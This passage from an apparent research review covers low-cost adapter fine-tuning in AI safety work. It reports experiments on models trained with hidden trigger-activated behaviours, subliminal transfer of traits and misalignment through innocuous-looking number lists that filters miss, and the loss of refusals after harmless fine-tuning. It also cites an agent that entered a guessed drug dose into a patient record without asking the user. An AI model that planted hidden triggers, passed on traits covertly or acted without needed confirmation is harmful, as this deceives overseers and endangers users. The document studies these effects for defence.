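Short runs also let researchers vary two things at once. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, asked whether misalignment spreads by topic or by the kind of task. They crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing), and misaligned a separate copy of a model for each of the twelve combinations. Each run fits on one GPU and takes 20 to 75 minutes.

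Misalignment spread more across subjects than across tasks. A model trained to tutor badly in one subject also tutored badly in the others, but misbehaved less when asked for a critique. Safety tests of a fine-tuned model should therefore vary the task as well as the subject.

They then tried to repair each of the twelve models with good data from each of the twelve cells, which takes 144 further runs. If each repair takes as long as the original training, the runs would occupy one GPU for 2 to 7.5 days. Most repairs brought misalignment close to zero, whichever cell the good data came from, which is encouraging. Given what happened to Rao and colleagues, though, the speed of such repairs needs checking against differences in the data.

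### Forty thousand adapters

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, asked whether a model can describe how fine-tuning has changed it. Such a description would be useful when someone publishes a fine-tuned model without its training data, which might have taught it a hidden behaviour. Asking the model directly seldom works, because its training didn't teach it to report on itself.

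Goel and colleagues at MIT made thousands of models with known changes and used them as training data. In the main experiment, each adapter made a model bring up a particular topic only when a message began with a secret code. One model answered questions normally unless the message began with the right code, in which case it worked basketball into every answer. The researchers made 4,760 of these rank-1 adapters for each of five models, kept 100 aside for testing, and used the rest to train one more adapter, of rank 16. With this adapter added, a changed model is supposed to name the topic it was trained on when asked.

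Another language model compared each answer with the true topic, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (nearly identical). For Qwen3-8B, the average scores on the 100 held-out adapters were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ask the changed model directly | 1.08 |
| Guess from its answers to twenty ordinary questions | 1.82 |
| Guess from twenty questions that include the secret code | 4.72 |
| Ask the model with the describing adapter added | 4.71 |

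The describing adapter did as well as a questioner who already knew the code. An AI agent without the code did badly, even though it could question both the original and the changed model twenty times.

Describing adapters scored higher when trained on more examples. On Qwen3-4B, the score was 2.3 with 36 changed models, 4.5 with 582 and 4.8 with all 4,660. Making hundreds of models for this purpose is practical only if each takes little compute to train. In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues trained 8,860 rank-8 adapters on invented news stories for each of two models, and the describing adapter had to supply the headline. It scored 4.2 on Qwen3-4B and 4.6 on Gemma3-4B.

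The adapters were cheap to train because several trained at once on the same frozen model. Each example in a batch of 8 or 16 passes through the shared weights and then through its own adapter. On an H100 at $2 an hour, a hidden-topic adapter took between 11 and 42 seconds and cost 0.6 to 2.4 cents, depending on model size. A news adapter took under four seconds and cost 0.2 cents. The two experiments add up to about 41,500 adapters, 183 hours of GPU time and $365, so one H100 could train them all in under eight days.

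Storage would have ruled out full-parameter copies anyway. At 16 GB each, 4,760 copies of Qwen3-8B would fill 76 TB, while the same number of rank-1 adapters takes up about 52 GB in total.

The results are narrower than the scores suggest. An adapter trained to name topics could not summarize news, and one trained to summarize news could not name topics; both scored close to 1. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret code, it found none of the 100. They suspect this task is inherently harder, much as working out a password from the program that checks it is harder than seeing what the program does once you have the password. The describing adapter was also trained only on rank-1 changes. It still worked on adapters up to rank 64, but on fully fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-4B its score fell from 4.8 to 2.8. On Gemma3-4B it fell only to 4.6.

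### A reasoning model for nine dollars

In *Tina* (2025), Wang, Asilis and colleagues at the University of Southern California used adapters to improve a model, whereas the earlier cases used them to damage or mark one. They trained a 1.5B reasoning model, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, using GRPO with a reward for correct maths answers. Their best model averaged 50.6 percent over six maths and science tests, compared with 41.2 percent for the starting model. It solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, up from 7.

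The advertised cost is $9, with $8 for training and $1 for testing. Training ran for 450 steps on two L40S cards at about $1 an hour each, so it took around four hours. The weights of a 1.5B model need only 3 GB in 16 bits, so one L40S could probably have done the training in about twice the time.

The $9 covers only training up to the best saved version of the best model. The complete run, including tests of all its saved versions, cost $31, and the whole project cost $526. Wang and colleagues also chose the best version by its scores on the same six tests they report, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would on a fresh test. Yin and colleagues started from the same model and gained only about two points from LoRA.

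Four of the five Tina models beat the models given full-parameter training on the same data, the best one by nine points. But that model's fully trained counterpart scored 41.6, barely above the starting model, so its training run may have gone badly. The strongest fully trained model scored 48.7, and the Tina model trained on the same data scored 48.4. Tina is good evidence that a few dollars of training can improve a small model at maths, but weaker evidence that adapters beat full training.

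### Renting the training

Researchers without a suitable GPU can rent computing through Tinker, a Thinking Machines Lab service that runs training on the company's clusters while users control it from their own code. The service was free at first. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the launch that Tinker chooses the hardware for each job and recovers from failures automatically. Groups at Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had already tried it on work ranging from theorem proving to reinforcement learning, according to *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Launches First Product, Tinker API*.

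Tinker charges by the token, with separate rates for reading prompts, writing answers and training. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists the training rate for Qwen3-8B as $0.40 per million tokens, rising to $0.44 on 17 July 2026. At the higher rate, one training pass over 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each costs $4.40. A GRPO run of 300 steps, with eight 1,000-token answers per step, costs about $1 for training, plus the charge for writing the answers.

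Huynh estimates that, for small models, Tinker costs two to four times as much as renting a GPU directly. Huynh writes for Beam, a cloud company with an interest in the comparison, but figures from Goel and colleagues also suggest that Tinker costs more. They trained each news adapter on about 22,600 tokens of stories. One pass over those tokens would cost about a cent at Tinker's rate for Qwen3-8B, compared with the 0.2 cents they paid using Qwen3-4B, which is half the size.

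Tinker makes most sense for models too large for a single card. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that Tinker had added Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, whose weights take 500 GB even at 4 bits. The 65B model that QLoRA fitted on a 48 GB card is close to the limit for one professional card.

Tinker trains only adapters. A researcher who finds some odd behaviour there has to go elsewhere to learn whether full-parameter training produces it too.

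### What universities had to work with

One of the more ambitious projects to use Unsloth needed more than a single GPU. In *TÜDÜM*, Bingöl and Türkoğlu (2026), at Ankara University, wanted a model that reasons in Turkish. Models often reason in English before answering a Turkish question in Turkish, so a Turkish student has trouble following the reasoning. They trained a rank-64 adapter on a 27B Qwen model with Unsloth and TRL, using four H200 data-center GPUs. They then used a variant of GRPO on maths problems.

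The 16-bit weights of a 27B model take 54 GB, which fits on one H200. But the supervised stage made five passes over about 16,000 examples of up to 32,768 tokens each, so the other cards probably served mainly to speed up training. Part of the computing took place at a Turkish national centre.

After supervised training the model mostly reasoned in Turkish, but its average over six tests fell from 81.7 to 75.8 percent. Reinforcement learning raised it to 78.1. The biggest loss was in following precise instructions, where the score fell from 88.6 to 72.9 and recovered only to 74.9 with reinforcement learning, whose maths rewards did not teach that skill.

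The hardware in these studies gives a rough picture of what academic groups can reach:

| Study | What they trained | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Askin and colleagues | adapters on 7B to 14B models | one GPU per run |
| Goel and colleagues | adapters on 1B to 8B models | one H100 (for the timings) |
| Wang and colleagues | adapters on a 1.5B model, with GRPO | two L40S |
| Bingöl and Türkoğlu | an adapter on a 27B model | four H200 (supervised stage) |
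| Drake and Eberstadt | an adapter on a 32B model | one desktop GPU |
| Drake and Eberstadt | every weight of a 32B model | eight H100 |

Drake and Eberstadt chose 32B because it was the largest size they could train in full, and eight H100s were the most that Oxford's shared computing facility could give them in practice. Goel and colleagues paid for their work partly with a compute grant. Both groups got as far as a paper, so the typical student probably has less computing power.

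### The cost of data and judging

For many of these projects, training cost less than generating the data or testing the models. Goel and colleagues spent about $120 generating text for the news adapters and about $35 training them. In the best Tina run, testing all the saved versions cost $17 and training cost $14. Askin and colleagues had Gemini write 54,000 prompts for their grid, each with a good and a bad answer.

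Making usable data also takes several rounds of filtering. For the maths part of their supervised data, Bingöl and Türkoğlu began with 12,368 solutions written by a DeepSeek model. They dropped those that were not in Turkish, then the wrong ones, and kept 9,566. For the reinforcement learning, they had a smaller model try each problem twelve times and discarded 1,652 that it never solved and 531 that it always solved. That left 2,339 problems that were hard enough to learn from but that the model could sometimes solve.

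Judging misaligned answers is harder still, because no program can check them. Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.60 between the scores of their judge, GPT-5.4, and human ratings of 200 answers. Drake and Eberstadt saved money by running an 80B Qwen model as the judge on their desktop machine. Its verdicts matched GPT-4o's on 97.8 percent of 678 answers. Judges easily agree on harmless answers, so the correlation of 0.976 between the two models' alignment scores is better evidence that the Qwen judge was adequate.

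Two laboratories that report the same rate of misaligned answers may also have made quite different models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets that cause emergent misalignment, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with almost the same overall rate on the usual eight questions could differ greatly in what they did wrong.

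A careful test of this kind needs more than one GPU. The design includes harmless versions of twelve of the datasets as controls, which brings the total to about 200 fine-tuned models. Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 test items and sampled ten answers to each open-ended one, so each model could write up to 32,000 answers. Two judges scored every answer. One was Llama 3.1 70B in 16-bit form, whose weights alone take 140 GB, more than the 96 GB that full-parameter training of an 8B model needs before activations.

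## Subliminal learning: a safety finding that may depend on the adapter

An experiment that uses only adapters can't show whether its result holds for fine-tuning in general. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the adapters cause it. Other groups have since found the effect without adapters, though it is often much weaker.

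### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues started with two copies of one model and gave one of them, the *teacher*, a trait. In the simplest case, they used a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) telling it that it loves owls. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and a filter removed every reply that contained anything else. They used supervised fine-tuning to train the other copy, the *student*, on the remaining lists without the system prompt. Afterwards, the student often named the owl as its favourite animal. To measure the effect of training on numbers alone, they trained a control student on lists from a teacher without the trait.

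The traits also included misalignment, and the data included code and written-out reasoning. That makes the effect a safety concern, because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. A filter looking for bad content would find nothing in the lists. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports that a simple classifier trained to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

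Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results from GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains a model, so outsiders can't tell whether those results involved adapters. The service no longer offers fine-tuning of the GPT-4.x models, so nobody can rerun those experiments. For open-weight models, Cloud and colleagues used rank-8 adapters, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, and found the effect for only a few animals.

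Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect in Qwen, also with rank-8 adapters, trained with Unsloth and TRL. After training on lists from a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump, the student named Trump in about 78 percent of its answers about politicians, against 0.06 percent for the control student. The effect was smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral 8B. For some animals it reversed, and a student of the teacher that favored dogs named dogs less often than the control did.

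### Ten thousand runs

Nief and colleagues ran about 10,000 experiments, each taking just under an hour on a single A100, H100 or H200. In each one, a teacher wrote 10,000 usable lists, a student trained on them for three passes, and the researchers asked it 50 questions 100 times each. For Qwen2.5-7B, this was the percentage of answers that contained the teacher's animal:

| Animal | Untrained | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
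|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 15.4 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.2 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 10.3 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 35.3 | 71.9 | 6.5 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.6 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 21.4 | 13.5 | 0.9 |

The effect rose with rank and then fell, and it disappeared under full-parameter training. The exact position of each peak is uncertain, because the paper's text puts the strongest effect for wolf and eagle at rank 64, while these figures put it at 32 and 128. Results also varied a good deal with the random seed used to generate the lists, and much less with the training seed.

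To locate the trait, they switched the adapter on and off for individual tokens and layers while the student answered. Qwen's default system prompt introduces the model by name. The student kept most of its preference when the adapter was active only at the word "Qwen", and lost nearly all of it when the adapter was active everywhere except at that word. Most of the effect came from feed-forward matrices in the first half of the model's layers.

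Changing the system prompt between training and testing also removed most of the effect. At rank 32, the student of the teacher that preferred wolves named wolves 50.4 percent of the time with its training prompt and 12.9 percent with an empty one. A preference that depends on one familiar word in the prompt is a less worrying way for misalignment to spread than one that appears in every conversation.

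### Two routes to the same numbers

In the proposed mechanism, the student has to reproduce the teacher's slightly skewed choice of numbers. It could do this by memorizing the skew or by taking on the teacher's preference, because inside this model a change that favours cats also shifts the numbers a little. Nief and colleagues suggest that adapters of certain ranks learn the preference. To support this, they used singular value decomposition to split the trained change to each matrix into components. Below rank 64, the strongest component alone reproduced most of the effect.

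Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) gave a similar account in the same month in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A *steering vector* is a fixed direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They found that a system prompt about cats acts much like adding such a vector, and that the student learns to add a similar one. When they reset the student's activations along that direction to their values before training, more than half of the trait disappeared. Full-parameter training did not transfer the trait on Qwen, Llama or OLMo models, which they attribute to the student learning the vector more weakly.

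Their theory also predicted which traits would transfer. Steering toward rabbits, frogs, giraffes or raccoons did not make the untrained Qwen model name those animals, and students of teachers that preferred them did not pick up the preference. A later experiment weakens this evidence, because frogs and rabbits transferred strongly at rank 1.

### Tuning each rank and adding data

That experiment comes from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the most complete reply to the artifact claim. Lawrence Feng had made the paper's main point in July 2026, in the post *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*.

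Feng and colleagues' main objection concerns the learning rate. Nief and colleagues used one rate, 0.0002, for all ranks and set $\alpha$ equal to the rank, which cancels the usual division by $r$. The expected first update of a rank-64 adapter is then about 64 times that of a rank-1 adapter, and the smallest adapters barely changed. When Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison at that shared rate, they got the inverted U. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the effect instead fell steadily as rank rose.

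Tuning alone did not bring the effect back under full-parameter training, but more data did. These are some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B, each at its best learning rate:

| Teacher's animal | Different lists | What they trained | Preference shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10,000 | Rank 8 | 62 |
| Cat | 10,000 | Rank 128 | 0 |
| Cat | 10,000 | Rank 128, with a penalty on large weights | 78 |
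| Cat | 25,800 | Rank 1 | 87 |
| Cat | 25,800 | Every weight | 3 |
| Owl | 250,000 | Rank 128 | 92 |
| Owl | 1,000,000 | Every weight | 86 |

Feng and colleagues attribute this to how hard the lists are to memorize. A model with many free parameters can fit 10,000 lists one by one without learning what they have in common. Each new list makes memorizing harder, but adopting the teacher's preference is equally hard however many lists there are. A low rank, or a penalty on large weights, also leaves less room for memorizing. Even after 40 passes over the same 10,000 lists, high-rank students ended up below the level that two passes over 25,800 different lists produced.

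The fully trained owl student also seems to have learned something similar to the adapters. The change to its weights was spread over roughly 1,900 directions in each matrix, and the strongest eight accounted for only 3 percent of its squared size. When Feng and colleagues kept only those eight and scaled them up to the size of the whole change, the student showed the preference 86 percent of the time, the same as with the whole change.

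However, they chose each learning rate by how strongly the student showed the trait. That is a fair way to test whether the effect can occur, but a developer would choose the rate that best fits the data. When they chose rates by the loss on unseen lists, the cat and dolphin preferences still transferred at low rank, while the owl and dog preferences transferred little at any rank. Subliminal learning therefore does not require adapters, and even with adapters, ordinary tuning might sometimes fail to produce it.

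Two other groups also found subliminal learning when they trained all of the student's parameters. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, gave the teacher its trait through a steering vector instead of a system prompt. They trained every weight on 10,000 lists, and the trait transferred in four models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, including Llama and Phi models on which the original method had failed. Feng and colleagues repeated this on Qwen with one seed. Fully trained students again acquired the trait, less strongly than students trained with adapters for owl and cat and about equally for dog. Whether the effect is an artifact of the adapter thus depends on how strong a signal the teacher puts into the data.

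*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-VL, a model that also reads images, using 100,000 lists. The trait answer became about 48 times as likely at rank 8 and 31 times as likely at rank 256, so the effect declined much less with rank than in the June experiments. Students fully fine-tuned on the cat lists still generated cats more often than the original model did.

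One harder trait still supports the claim that subliminal learning is an artifact of the adapter. Feng and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Students trained on the teacher's number lists learned this best with adapters of rank 3 to 8. Students that trained every weight did not learn it at any learning rate tested, although they matched the teacher's numbers just as closely. The full-parameter result comes from one seed, and Feng and colleagues did not try a larger set of lists.

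Preference training can also pass on hidden traits. Feng and colleagues took existing preference pairs and kept those in which a system prompt about loving owls most increased a model's preference for the chosen answer. DPO on these pairs gave a 1B student a liking for owls, and low-rank adapters transferred it more strongly than full-parameter training. Raising $\beta$, which holds the student closer to its reference model, also strengthened the transfer. Someone who chooses a small adapter and a high $\beta$ to be cautious would therefore get more of this side effect.

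### Does emergent misalignment need an adapter?

Emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that follows narrow bad training, may also depend on the adapter. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32B Qwen model on insecure code, and it was misaligned about ten times as often with an adapter as after full-parameter training. A badly chosen learning rate for the full-parameter runs does not explain the gap, because misaligned answers never exceeded 1.6 percent of the coherent prose answers at any of three learning rates, with one to three passes through the data. The gap also held across four seeds and in the model's pretrained version, where the rates were 1.8 percent with an adapter and 0.1 percent with full-parameter training.

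Among the adapters, the rate fell as rank rose, from 10.4 percent at rank 1 to 7.4 at rank 8, 5.1 at rank 32 and 1.3 at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt's explanation, which resembles the one for subliminal learning, is that a small adapter has too little room to learn the narrow skill of writing flawed code. Training instead strengthens a general tendency toward bad behaviour that the model already has and that also fits the examples. With more room, the model learns only the narrow skill.

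The result depends on the training data. Full-parameter training on bad medical advice made the same 32B model misaligned in 22 percent of its answers, compared with 1 percent after good medical advice, and the rate was similar in a 7B model. So emergent misalignment does not need an adapter, but the insecure-code version that Betley and colleagues found first may need one in this model family. Their GPT-4o result doesn't show whether an adapter is needed, because it also came from OpenAI's undisclosed training method.

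The link with rank is less certain. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested ranks 4, 16 and 128 on three datasets, including insecure code and bad medical advice, and found that misalignment rose with rank. It used one seed per setting. If the runs also shared a learning rate, the larger adapters may have become more misaligned only because they took larger steps. Drake and Eberstadt saw no peak at low rank in 7B or 14B models, so the peak they found in the 32B model may be specific to that model. Domingues and colleagues note that measured misalignment rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off scores, so we can learn little about the training method by comparing rates between studies.

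### The control, and what it costs

When several changes to a model would fit the training data equally well, the adapter's rank limit influences which one the model learns. The way a trait spreads in an experiment may therefore be an effect of that limit. For example, Askin and colleagues found that misalignment spreads more across subjects than across kinds of task, but all their runs used rank-32 adapters. Nobody knows yet whether the pattern would hold if training could change every weight.

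Settling such a question would take a full-parameter run on the same model, data and test questions, with its learning rate tuned separately to best fit held-out training data rather than to give the largest effect. Both methods also need several seeds and a run on harmless data. If the effect is missing from the full run, the researcher has to add new examples before attributing the effect to the adapter, since 25,800 lists gave 3 percent where far larger sets gave strong transfer. Drake and Eberstadt met most of these conditions but had only 6,000 examples of insecure code, so a larger set might still produce the effect.

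Training all 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B takes 91 GB of memory by the 12-byte rule, or about 61 GB if the optimizer keeps its averages in 16 bits. One data-center card can hold that, but a home card can't. Nief and colleagues did all their runs on single cards. Adding data also lengthens training, and one pass over 500,000 lists is about 17 times as much training as each of the June runs.

Cheap adapters helped create this problem by letting many groups publish findings about fine-tuning without training a full model. They also made it possible to look for the cause. The June experiments took about 12,000 GPU hours, which is 500 days on one card, or $24,000 at $2 an hour. One person could run a smaller check with five ranks and three seeds each, which would take about 15 hours plus the time to tune the learning rates. It would show whether a result changes with rank before anyone pays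 for the full-parameter run.

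## What ordinary fine-tuning does to an open model's safety behaviour

Fine-tuning an open-weight model on harmless data, such as school maths, may make it refuse fewer harmful requests. This differs from emergent misalignment, which follows training on bad examples, and from deliberate removal of safety behaviour, which researchers have repeatedly shown to be cheap on open models.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) described this accidental loss of safety early, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary collections of instructions and answers. They sent the models 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, a Stanford collection of general instructions with helpful answers, 31.8 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers got a 5. Mixing 250 to 1,000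 examples of refusals into the training data lowered this to about 20 percent, still worse than before fine-tuning.

Their example of a victim is a company that turns a model into a tutor for school pupils and trusts its original safety training. The tutor may teach well, so nothing would alert the company to the loss.

### Why harmless data weakens refusals

Supervised fine-tuning does not reward the model for continuing to refuse if none of the example answers is a refusal. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model forgets its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful conflicts with that safety training.

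Later researchers attributed the loss of safety to a few unusual examples whose gradients point against the earlier safety training. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Routing Breaks* by training all the parameters of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, two of which they had given extra safety training, on 100 harmless examples. After training on random examples, the models answered 63 to 83 percent of harmful test requests. After training on the examples that conflicted least with safety training, they still answered 53 to 71 percent, so conflicting examples worsen the loss of safety but are not its main cause.

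Guo and colleagues think that the fine-tuned model still recognizes a harmful request, but that this no longer makes it refuse. To check, they examined each layer's internal state just before the model wrote the first word of its answer. They converted each state into word scores, as if that layer were the last, and compared the scores of refusing and complying words. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher.

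The ease of repair also suggests that the fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests. After the model was fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, training on ten refusals brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero. After 5,000 examples, 50 refusals were enough. In one version of the model, making every answer begin with an apology cut harmful answers from 59.6 to 2.1 percent without changing any weights.

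They also copied the final layer's internal state from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 97 percent of the original preference for refusing, and they conclude that the final layer causes the change. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because that state almost entirely determines the next word. Copying it would restore nearly any behaviour, wherever in the model the damage occurred.

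### Adapters and full-parameter training

Guo and colleagues also compared full-parameter training with a rank-32 adapter, using examples from Alpaca. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests answered and the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam:

| Model and training | Harmful answers before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU before | MMLU after 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
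| Llama 3.1 8B, full-parameter | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, adapter | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full-parameter | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, adapter | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 71.7 |

The adapter looks much safer, but the full-parameter runs damaged the model so badly that the comparison is hard to use. MMLU questions have four options, so a score of 28.0 is close to guessing, and nobody would deploy that model. A lower learning rate might have preserved both its knowledge and its refusals.

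The adapter results matter more to someone with a single GPU. After adapter training, the two standard models showed no loss of safety with 100 examples, but Llama showed a serious loss with 5,000. The two Llama versions with extra safety training answered none of the harmful requests before adapter training, but 11.0 and 24.5 percent of them after 100 examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that ordinary adapter training on GSM8K, the school maths problems, substantially weakened safety in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, though less than harmful data did.

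### Measuring safety at the point where the model is useful

The ruined models in that table illustrate a complaint by Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and two colleagues at Canada's National Research Council. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues that studies of this problem choose their training settings almost arbitrarily, though the number of passes through the data, the rank and the layers can all change how safe the result is. People usually keep the version that does their task best, so researchers should measure that version's safety.

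They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on five harmless datasets. Four have answers that a program can check: GSM8K, two sets of science questions (ARC and Science10k) and BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. The fifth was Alpaca. For each model and dataset, they tried adapters of rank 16 and 64, on either the query and value matrices alone or all the linear layers. Each of the 80 runs lasted five passes over the data, and they tested the model after each pass, for a total of 400 tested models.

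All of this ran on one A100 rented through Google Colab. The training used TRL, with the other settings taken from Unsloth's documentation, so the runs resemble what a hobbyist would do.

They tested safety with 1,840 harmful requests, and Llama Guard 3, a Meta model trained to spot unsafe text, judged the answers. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes and then less common, while accuracy on the task kept rising. The most accurate version usually came from the last pass. By then, both 8B models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, and only the 1B model was less safe on average. A study that stopped after one pass would have found a larger loss of safety and lower accuracy.

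The table compares the models before training with the most accurate version from each set of runs. It gives the percentage of harmful answers:

| Training task | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science10k | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| ARC | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| BoolQ | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

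In 13 of the 16 cases the rate fell or rose by less than three points. Over the same GSM8K training, Llama 8B's accuracy rose from 45.9 to 68.5 percent.

The two alarming figures, for the Qwen models trained on ARC, are probably mostly false positives. ARC answers are single letters, and models trained on them tended to answer everything with a single letter, including harmful requests. Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Such replies give the user no dangerous information, although the model has also lost the ability to explain a refusal. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring coherence as well as safety.

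Other measurement choices also changed the conclusions. After training on GSM8K, Llama 8B was safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. A second judge, which checked whether the model had complied with the request, gave higher rates than Llama Guard. For the 1B model, the two judges often disagreed about whether safety was improving or getting worse.

Guo and colleagues used different requests and a different judge, which may explain part of the gap from the 44.8 percent they found for an adapter on the same Llama 8B model. The training data may matter too. Training on Alpaca teaches a model to do whatever it is told, which probably works against refusing more directly than training on maths does.

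The June results are reassuring for the 8B models, but they cover only adapters, supervised training and requests in English. Vishnubhotla and colleagues do not know why safety recovers in the later passes.

### Safety training that survived

Plaut (March 2026, revised August), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied a different kind of safety. An *agent* is a model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a file system or a medical records program, and it can do harm while following a legitimate request. In one test, a user asked for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes drug without giving the amount. Qwen2.5-7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record, whereas a safe agent would have asked the user for the amount.

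The tests came from ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which another language model simulates the tools. Judges, also language models, scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. All 19 open-weight models tested scored poorly on safety to begin with. Plaut had expected to find safe models and see helpfulness training reduce their safety, but had to train them to be safe first.

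The training had two stages, both using DPO with adapters. In the first stage, the preferred answer in each pair was the safer attempt at a task. Plaut then merged the adapter into the model and trained a new adapter on pairs where the preferred answer was the more helpful attempt. The reference model for the second stage was the safety-trained model, not the original. Other runs used only one stage or reversed the order.

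Plaut used four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and repeated each run with three seeds. Half of the tasks were for training and half for testing, and the judge that scored a trained model was never the one whose scores had shaped its training pairs. With rank-16 adapters and $\beta = 0.05$, the average scores over all four models and both judges were:

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
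| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |

Plaut measures *persistence* as the share of the safety gain that remains after the second stage, compared with a model trained only for helpfulness:

$$\frac{2.24 - 1.48}{2.39 - 1.48} = 0.84.$$

So on average 84 percent of the gain survived, and the average was the same at $\beta = 0.1$. With rank-64 adapters, the averages at the two $\beta$ values were 80 and 92 percent. For individual models at rank 16, the share ranged from 64 percent to slightly over 100 percent.

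The main weakness of the result, also visible in the table, is that training for helpfulness alone did not make the models more helpful. Their average score was 2.22 before and 2.21 after. Applied to the safety-trained models, it recovered only 0.14 of the 0.74 points of helpfulness that safety training had removed. A second stage that changes so little would probably leave safety mostly intact. Plaut acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective and has not ruled this out.

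The experiment also used only one benchmark and one training method. Each run took about 20 GPU-hours, and the whole project about 400 GPU-days. Full-parameter DPO did not fit on the available hardware, so it is unknown whether safety would persist equally well if the second stage changed every weight.

Plaut's result is compatible with the studies of refusals, because a model could keep asking for a missing dose and still stop refusing harmful requests. The training also differed, since Plaut's second stage penalized straying from the safety-trained model and supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty. Plaut doubts that the penalty explains why the behaviour persisted, because the first stage had the same penalty and still changed the models a great deal. But the first stage may have had stronger preference pairs to learn from.

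The March and June results are closer to each other than to the 2023 warning. In both, a mid-sized model kept most of its safety behaviour after a complete run of adapter training on harmless data.

### Methods that protect refusals

The simplest protection is to add examples of refusals to the training data, but it does not always work. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, using full-parameter training on GSM8K with one safety example for every ten maths problems. Harmful answers fell from 20.8 to 13.6 percent in Llama-2-7B-Chat but rose from 3.6 to 6.7 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Training on refusals afterwards, as Guo and colleagues did, looks more effective. Scores on three knowledge tests mostly held up after that training, but such tests would not show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless questions.

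*SafeLoRA* needs no extra data or training. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from the fact that developers often publish both the pretrained and the chat version of a model. For each layer, the difference between the two,

$$V = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{pretrained}},$$

shows how post-training, including safety training, moved the weights. After ordinary adapter training, the method takes the adapter's change $\Delta W = BA$ and computes

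$$C\,\Delta W, \qquad C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert},$$

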